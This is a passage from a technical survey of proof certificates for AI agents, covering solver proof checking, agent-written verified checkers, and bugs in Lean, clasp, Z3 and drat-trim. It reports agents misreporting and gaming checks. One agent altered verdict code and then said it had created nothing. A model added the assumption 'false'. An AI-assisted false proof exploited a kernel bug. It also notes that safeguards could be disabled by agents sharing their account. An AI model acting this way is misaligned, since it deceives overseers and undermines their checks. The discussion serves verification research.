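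Checking a proof can take longer than producing it, even for SAT. In Szeider's case study on Keller graphs, which come from a conjecture about tiling space with cubes, solving took 51 hours of processor time and importing took 199. An argument that removed symmetric cases accounted for 180 of the 199 hours.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The proof is a mathematical argument rather than the log of a solver's search, but as with such a log, readers don't have to trust whoever wrote it.

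Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published the checking times on the day of the release. Lean can export a proof as plain data for other checkers to read, and this export took up 61.6 GB, or 7.7 GB compressed. Two independently written checkers accepted it:

| Checker | Elapsed time | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| con-leche | 3 minutes 15 seconds | 64 |
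| nanoda | 27 minutes 42 seconds | 80 |

Lean's own kernel, which can use only one thread, was still checking the export when Sutherland last updated the page that evening. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result, reports that the kernel had accepted the proof by the next day. The communities also had to confirm that the theorem stated the Riemann hypothesis. This was quick because Lean's mathematics library already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two programs confirmed that the new theorem matched it.

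Some checks failed for reasons unrelated to the proof's correctness. Older versions of two checkers declined the export because they did not support one of its definitions. Another checker, lean4lean, hit its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. An agent that treated every failure as a rejection would have told its user that a correct proof was wrong.

Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) repeated the main checks on other computers and got the same result. On 25 November a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a percent of the original length, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that one too. The first proof an AI system finds can therefore be far longer than necessary. However, the number of lines is only a rough guide to how much computation checking takes, since a single line can require a long computation.

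A readable explanation is taking much longer than the checks. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft, written with the help of several AI models. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright. Mathematicians could be sure that the theorem was true well before anyone had written an explanation of why that they could follow.

### What makes checking cheaper

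Hints are a major reason SAT proofs can be checked so quickly, and Vandesande and colleagues suggest adding them to MaxSAT proofs. It is uncertain how much time this would save. PBLean, Szeider's Lean importer for VeriPB proofs, reads a version of the format that already contains hints. It still took 200 seconds to check a proof about a graph with 101 vertices, while RoundingSat had solved the problem in 29 seconds (Szeider). But Lean checks proofs slowly, so a faster checker might benefit more from hints.

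Developers are also working on a trimmer for VeriPB proofs, like those that already exist for SAT, and on a faster checker.

Several processors can share the work of checking a proof. Each RUP step depends on earlier clauses, but one thread can test step 900 on the assumption that steps 1 to 899 are correct, while other threads test those steps. If every step passes, the whole proof is valid, because the first faulty step would have failed its own test. Philipp's checker works this way when a proof contains only RUP steps, and otherwise checks one step at a time. It ran about 2.6 times as fast with eight threads as with one, judging by its times relative to lrat-trim.

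A solver can also skip proving claims that the final answer does not depend on. Ihalainen and colleagues solved 716 problems when a proof-logging solver did all the optimization. When Gurobi did most of the optimization, they solved 737 if the proof-logging solver confirmed every improvement in the lower bound, and 746 if it confirmed only the last improvement.

The choice of proof format can matter more than any of these. Szeider's LRAT certificate for the pigeonhole principle with only ten pigeons and nine holes is 63.4 MB. A Lean tool that rebuilds such certificates step by step ran out of memory on it. Proofs in formats that allow adding inequalities stay short on this problem.

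How a proof assistant processes a certificate makes a similar difference to checking time. When PBLean built a Lean proof for every step, a graph with 29 vertices took 20 seconds, and every tested graph with 37 or more vertices exceeded the one-minute limit. When it ran a checker that Szeider had already proved correct, the 29-vertex graph took less than a second.

### Building the solver and the checker

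Few developers publish how long it took them to add proofs to a solver, but the amount of code gives some idea. Philipp's AI agents wrote checkers for three kinds of proof, each as a fast program in Rust and a set of definitions and proofs in Isabelle:

| Kind of proof | Lines of Rust | Lines of Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 7,677 | 1,408 |
| Answer-set programming | 33,660 | 9,354 |
| SMT | 45,908 | 14,624 |

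The SMT checker took about six times as much Rust as the SAT checker, as expected for a format with many more rules. The agents wrote another 12,503 lines of Isabelle for bit-level arithmetic, which the SMT checker doesn't cover.

Changing a solver to log proofs can be harder than writing a checker, because each of the solver's many shortcuts needs a justification. Philipp's agents modified the answer-set solver clingo in seven stages. After the first stage, clingo could log proofs only with many of its techniques turned off. Later stages restored these techniques one group at a time, though some settings still produce no proof. After each stage, both checkers had to accept every proof from a large set of problems, and the modified solver's answers had to match the original's.

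An agent's developer can avoid most of this work by choosing a solver that already logs proofs, but loses speed or convenience. Ihalainen and colleagues, for example, gave up the problems that only Gurobi could solve in time.

### When an agent should check

An agent should check a small result before it replies. The two-line proof about the product features takes far less time to check than the model takes to write a sentence. The same goes for any "satisfiable" verdict, however long the search took. For larger SAT problems, waiting for the check is usually still reasonable. In Szeider's example, it would have added 11 to 54 minutes to a job of almost five hours.

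Waiting for a proof also makes sense when the user will take an irreversible action based on the answer. Someone about to send a chip design to the factory would rather wait overnight than discover later that the answer "no timing leak" was wrong.

If a check takes hours and the user can change course later, the agent can reply first and check afterwards. For an optimization problem, only the proof that the answer is the best possible has to wait. Confirming that a staff schedule obeys all the rules and costs 1,800 takes moments, while proving that no schedule costs less can take much longer. The reply could read, "This schedule obeys all your rules and costs 1,800. We are still checking whether a cheaper one exists." Ordinary software, not the language model, should add the result when the check ends. If the checker runs out of time, the claim stays unchecked but may still be true. For example,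 the 210 MaxSAT proofs that the checker failed to finish may all be valid.

Sending a certificate unchecked makes sense when the recipient has a checker and would not rely on the agent's check anyway, as with an auditor or another company's software. The recipient then has to do the checking, and if there are many recipients, each of them repeats it. A quick check by the sender can still be worthwhile, since it catches damaged files and failed runs before they waste anyone's time. When the proof is too large to send, the agent can instead send the formula and the solver's version and settings. The recipient then has to solve the problem again but need not store the proof. Someone who asks a question in a chat window and has no checker cannot use a certificate file alone, so the agent's software has to check it.

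## Agent systems that demand certificates, and what they still trust

Some agent systems discard a tool's answer unless a checker accepts a certificate for it, so the agent doesn't decide whether the answer needs checking. A careless or dishonest agent can still waste time with bad proposals, but it can't get a false claim accepted unless something in the trusted base fails. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to guarantee that the claim is true.

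### Models that propose and checkers that decide

In ProofSketcher, by Kommuru and colleagues, a language model outlines a mathematical proof and labels each step as a rewrite, case split, induction or contradiction. A small program called the kernel expands each step into exact statements that need proof. For example, if the model splits a problem into even and odd n, the kernel produces one statement that assumes n is even and one that assumes it is odd. The kernel proves some statements itself and sends others to an outside solver, whose answer counts only if a checker accepts its certificate. When a step fails, the model gets a reason, such as a missing lemma, and rewrites only that step.

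ProofSketcher proved 92.21 percent of the competition problems in the miniF2F test, compared with 88.93 percent for the best of the other systems. On two harder tests it proved 58.25 and 44.62 percent, also more than the other systems. Kommuru and colleagues did not run it without the certificate requirement, so the results don't show how many proofs it loses because of that requirement. The trusted base consists of the kernel, the certificate checker, the store of accepted proofs and the program that translates statements for the solver.

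*ShannonProver* (2026) applies the same division of labour to proofs about cryptography. An agent chooses the steps, and the proof assistant EasyCrypt accepts or rejects each one. When the agent finishes, the software recompiles the whole file from scratch and rejects it if any step is "admitted", meaning assumed without proof. Such precautions are necessary because a file can compile and still prove less than it appears to. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated Lean code needs some tests before "checked in Lean" is good evidence. About 45 percent of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and nobody had yet run those tests systematically on that code.

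A certificate can also show that an agent is allowed to do something. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that tidies a user's notes by deleting drafts more than 30 days old. The agent proposes deleting a 52-day-old file that belongs to the user, and the software permits it. The agent then proposes deleting a team's design document from a shared folder. No proof exists that the user's policy allows this, so the software blocks the deletion, which a receipt would only have recorded afterward, and asks the agent for a new plan.

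### Safety proofs that still rest on a solver's word

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, ask a model for certificates about machines and other systems that change over time. One of their examples has two changing quantities, x₁ and x₂, which one can picture as a point moving on a plane. The point starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a circle of radius 1 around (2, 2). The model proposes a controller and this function:

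W = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

W is positive inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin, zero on it and negative outside. The certificate is valid if four conditions hold:

1. The controller never exceeds its limits.
2. W is at least zero wherever the point may start. It is, because W is at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 there.
3. W is negative everywhere in the forbidden circle. It is, because every point there is at least 1.8 from the origin.
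4. Wherever W is zero, the motion makes W increase, so a point on the circle's edge moves back inside.

Together, the conditions show that the point can never leave the circle around the origin. Each condition covers infinitely many points, so the software can't check it by substituting numbers. Instead, it uses a solver to search for a point that breaks the condition, and treats a result of "unsatisfiable" as proof that there is none. In this example, solvers confirmed the first three conditions. The fourth contains a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it ran out of time. The model then wrote a Lean proof, which Lean accepted on the third attempt.

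Cao and colleagues' system verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, compared with 63 when the model had only one attempt and no feedback. However, the system accepts a solver's answer of "unsatisfiable" without a proof. Of the 296 conditions behind the 81 certificates, 253 rest on a solver's answer alone and 43 on Lean proofs, so users must still trust several solvers.

Replacing those verdicts with proofs would be hard because many of the conditions involve nonlinear arithmetic over the real numbers, for which solvers still can't write checkable proofs in general. When Cao and colleagues required a Lean proof of every condition, only 64 of the same 81 certificates passed within the time limit. They therefore accepted a larger trusted base so they could verify more problems.

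### Verified checkers written entirely by agents

The system in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* leaves much less to trust. No solver, translation program or AI agent is trusted by default. Philipp takes the name from network security, where "zero trust" means trusting no component just because of its location. The system's agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every theory, proof and line of code. They built checkers for SAT, SMT and answer-set programming, which other agents could use to confirm answers from their own solvers.

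A human decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but reads none of the code or proofs. For a checker, the specification defines the formulas and the proof steps and states what acceptance must guarantee. The agents build a checker as follows:

1. They write the specification in Isabelle, together with a simple checker and a proof that it meets the specification. Isabelle turns this checker into a program.
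2. The human and other agents review the specification. The software then freezes it, so that the agents who work from it can't weaken it to make their task easier.
3. Separate agents write a faster checker in Rust. They prove it correct with Verus, against a line-by-line copy of the specification.
4. Another agent rebuilds everything from scratch and repeats the tests, because an agent's evidence about its own work doesn't count.

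If the user runs both checkers, a false certificate has to pass both to be accepted. Formulas about bit-level and floating-point arithmetic, however, have only an Isabelle checker. The two checkers are also not fully independent, because the agents that write the Rust version read the Isabelle definitions. A mistake in those definitions would probably end up in both.

Every component comes with a trust manifest, which lists what a user still has to trust, including any assumption a proof makes without justification, any unverified program that reads input, and any code that prints a verdict. A tool searches the code for such assumptions and raises an error if any are missing from the list.

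Verus relies on Z3, so the proofs about the Rust checkers initially depended on one of the solvers that Philipp had set out not to trust. The agents therefore extended Z3 to write certificates and had the new checkers examine every answer that Verus had received while verifying them. The Isabelle checkers depend on neither Verus nor Z3, so this is less circular than it seems. Z3 could still have given a correct proof of the wrong formula, so another program reconstructs each formula from Verus's records and compares it with the one that Z3 received.

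### What the checkers certified

The system certified all 3,726 formulas that Verus sent to Z3 for 20 program packages, and confirmed that each was the intended formula. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of the certificates, and the separate checker for bit-level arithmetic accepted the other 16.

This is a strong result for those packages but weak evidence about other people's programs. Three of the packages are the Rust checkers themselves, which account for 3,533 of the formulas. The other 17 are small examples, nine from an earlier tutorial of Philipp's and eight that an agent wrote to explore Verus's features. Philipp says the results don't estimate coverage for arbitrary Verus code. The system marks formulas about text strings, for instance, as "not certified", which leaves open whether they hold.

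For answer-set programming, the agents ran their modified clingo 16,015 times on about 3,400 programs. In 322 runs, it wrote no proof because it did not support the chosen settings. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of the remaining 15,693 runs, and the other 31 produced no valid proof. The programs came from the same collections that the agents used for testing during development, so coverage of new programs might be lower.

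Earlier in 2026, agents had done much worse at producing proofs. Janota and Olšák (2026), in *LLM2SMT*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a complete SMT solver for formulas about equality, with no human-written code. It solved 7,468 test problems, almost as many as Z3 (7,500) and cvc5 (7,494). But of 4,169 attempts to prove an "unsatisfiable" answer in Lean, only 285 succeeded. Most of the rest exceeded a time limit or failed because one of Lean's automatic proof tools couldn't complete the proof. Janota and Olšák found no wrong proofs, but the agent struggled to judge which steps it had to spell out. Philipp's agents used a newer model and also designed their own proof formats and checkers, so the model may explain only part of the difference.

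### False proofs and wrong verdicts in existing tools

Philipp also compared existing tools with the new checkers and with other independent ways of finding the right answer. This exposed defects in three proof checkers and five solvers:

| Tool | Kind | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | SAT proof checker | accepts an empty clause whose hints lead to no contradiction |
| lrat-trim 0.2.0 | SAT proof checker | lets the clause x ∨ ¬x force a value |
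| drat-trim | SAT proof checker | misreads numbers that start with a zero |
| clasp | answer-set solver inside clingo | wrong "unsatisfiable" and wrong "optimal" |
| Z3 | SMT solver | wrong verdicts about finite sets, and about division under some settings |
| Boolector, Bitwuzla | SMT solvers for bit-level arithmetic | wrong verdicts when a formula reuses a name |
| Sundance | SMT solver | valid proof of a problem other than the one asked |

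The defect in clasp shows how a solver can reach a wrong "unsatisfiable" through one plausible shortcut. In answer-set programming, everything is off unless a rule allows or requires it to be on. Take a program with two rules:

- If e is off or b is on, then b and c may each be on.
- b must be on.

No rule lets e be on, so e is off and the condition in the first rule holds. The program therefore has two solutions, b alone and b with c, but clasp reports none.

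Before it searches, clasp simplifies the rules. If an item appears in both a rule's condition and its choices, clasp deletes it from the choices. In this program it deletes b, even though the condition already holds because e is off, so the rule allows b. The deletion would be harmless if the condition could hold only with b on, because b can't justify itself. Here it leaves no rule that allows b to be on, which contradicts the second rule.

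The search that follows may be flawless, and its verdict is correct for the shortened program. Philipp's checkers avoid this problem by reading the original program and working out its clauses themselves, so they don't rely on the solver's version. Most clingo users would not encounter this bug, because clingo's first stage normally rewrites such rules before clasp receives them. It affects programs that people or other software write directly in clasp's input format.

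A defect in a proof checker is worse in one respect, because it can turn a solver's mistake into a "verified" result. For example, a formula that requires feature 8 to be on and feature 10 to be off is easy to satisfy. But if the file writes 10 as 010, drat-trim reads the number in base eight because of the leading zero, and gets 8. It then processes the formula as if it required feature 8 to be both on and off, and accepts a one-line proof that the formula is unsatisfiable.

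Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's developers had fixed theirs, and Z3's developers had closed all three reports, two of them with a fix. The formulas that Verus sent to Z3 did not trigger any of the SMT solvers' defects.

### Errors that the agents' own tests missed

Philipp's agents made mistakes too, and in several cases their own tests had passed. One specification defines the language Verus uses to give Z3 statements to prove. Separate agents reviewed it six times before Philipp froze it. Four of those reviews found serious faults, each time after the agents' own software had reported complete success. In the fourth review, the reviewer wrote a file that two trusted programs read differently, and the system certified a false claim. The agents corrected this, then compared the two programs on two million random or altered inputs and found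 no disagreement.

Another error concerned the printed verdict. The Rust checker for SAT proofs ends by calling one of two functions, which print either "verified" or a rejection. The correctness proof originally covered everything up to that point but not the choice of function. To test this, the agents swapped the two calls, and Verus still accepted the program as correct, even though it now printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. This is the narration gap in ordinary code, with no language model involved. The agents extended the proof so that a program with swapped calls now fails verification.

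A review found no errors in the program that reads formulas about bit-level and floating-point arithmetic. To check the program's tests, the reviewer also made 18 deliberately faulty versions, and the tests missed 15 of them. Three of the 15 could have led to false claims, including one that read "greater than" as "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which now catch all 18.

One of the agents' comparisons passed because the file names were wrong and it compared no files. The agent that combined the work noticed and reported this. Philipp's data are not enough to distinguish honest mistakes from attempts to game the tests. Either way, a "tests passed" message from the agent that did the work was weak evidence.

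### A test of the safeguards

Philipp then planted defects in the system to see which ones its safeguards would stop. No verified checker accepted a false proof, but the ordinary software that enforces the rules about specifications, tests and manifests had six gaps. The agents closed them, and when Philipp repeated the test, the safeguards stopped every planted defect. This doesn't show whether the repairs would work against new defects.

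In an earlier version of the test, one agent altered the code that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing. The safeguards stopped the attacks Philipp tried, but they run under the same computer account as the agents they restrict, so they could not be relied on against an agent that deliberately disabled them. Philipp recommends enforcing the rules from outside the agents' reach but has not yet built a system that does this.

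### What remains in the trusted base

The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. Users have to trust only a small part of that, plus some supporting code:

| Trusted code | Lines | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | 2,546 | review by a human and by agents |
| Copies of the specifications for Verus | 2,538 | review, and comparison of the two checkers |
| Input readers and other supporting code for the Isabelle checkers | 5,649 | tests |
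| Input reader of the Rust SMT checker | 1,659 | comparison with the Isabelle checker's reader |
| Code around the Rust checkers that handles files and prints verdicts | 1,150 | frozen and listed in the manifest |
| Tools that enforce the rules | 1,357 | tests |

That makes about 15,000 lines. No human has read the input readers, and one of them has no second version to compare it with. The table also leaves out software that other people wrote, some of it very large, such as Isabelle's kernel, several compilers and the part of Verus that translates Rust programs.

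Philipp knows of three bugs in the version of Verus that the system uses, each of which lets Verus accept a false statement about a program. Certificates don't catch these bugs because Verus sends Z3 the wrong formula, which Z3 then correctly proves. Philipp argues that the system's own results are safe because a checker that doesn't depend on Verus has also accepted every certificate. A developer who used Verus alone would not have that protection.

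The specifications matter most, but they don't cover everything. The SAT specification, for example, guarantees that an accepted formula is unsatisfiable but not that the checker accepts every valid proof. It also doesn't forbid the checker from copying the user's formula elsewhere. Almost all the agents, including the reviewers, ran on the same model, so they could easily share a misunderstanding.

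### When a proof assistant accepts a false proof

The kernel of a proof assistant can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1, you always reach 1. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had produced the "disproof" with the help of AI. It exploited a missing check in the kernel that made it possible to prove any statement, so it did not refute the conjecture. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report.

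The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. That version had an unrelated bug, and the proof was built to exploit both that bug and Lean's. De Moura, who created Lean and Z3, concludes that independent checkers still help, since the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep them up to date. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its author had copied that part of the design.

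Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more sceptical about second checkers and knows of no case in which one caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. Paulson prefers smaller kernels that start from a few axioms and derive features such as recursive functions instead of building them in. Isabelle takes this approach, which supports Philipp's choice of Isabelle as the foundation, but Paulson notes that it has also had bugs that let false proofs through.

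Paulson is right about the record, but the Collatz case is not strong evidence against second checkers. According to Lean (2026), nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, and its own bug had been fixed before the report, so an up-to-date copy would presumably have rejected the proof. A second false proof, described in Lean's August release notes, gives the sceptical view more support because both the kernel and nanoda accepted it, though the developers believed that lean4lean did not have the bug. According to the same notes, OpenAI's internal models found a further bug in the kernel. Adding a second checker still helps, but the two fail together more often than their separate authorship would suggest.

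Lean's developers responded by verifying checkers. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, closely supervised Claude as it wrote a checker called con-leche and proved that it can't accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche misbehave, so the developers also translated it into Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Since October 2026, Lean users have been able to run a proof through the official kernel and four others with a single command.

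Agents seem to have rarely tried to exploit such bugs deliberately so far. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But agents do take simpler shortcuts. Philipp cites a system for writing verified programs whose model learned to add the assumption "false", from which anything follows. Searching for unproved assumptions catches this, and is more urgent than adding a third kernel.

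### Compared with trusting the agent

The trusted base of a system like Philipp's is large in lines of code, because it includes entire compilers, but it is still much easier to trust than an agent's word. The same checker and compilers handle every answer, so a bug that one user finds can be fixed for everyone. A sceptic can rerun the check or use a different checker. By contrast, when an agent writes "The solver showed that no setting works", the user has nothing to rerun and has to trust both the solver and the agent's report of it, even though agents often misreport their work.

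The advantage depends on how much the certificate has to cover. For the two product features, a user needs only the SAT checker. Its specification is short enough to read in a few minutes, and someone who distrusts the compilers can check the two-line proof by hand. The SMT specification is much longer, and few users could judge whether it is right. Most would have to rely on Philipp's review and on reviews by agents that share a model.

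In either case, the user still has to trust the agent's translation of their rules into clauses, because someone asking a question in a chat window usually has nobody to check the translation.
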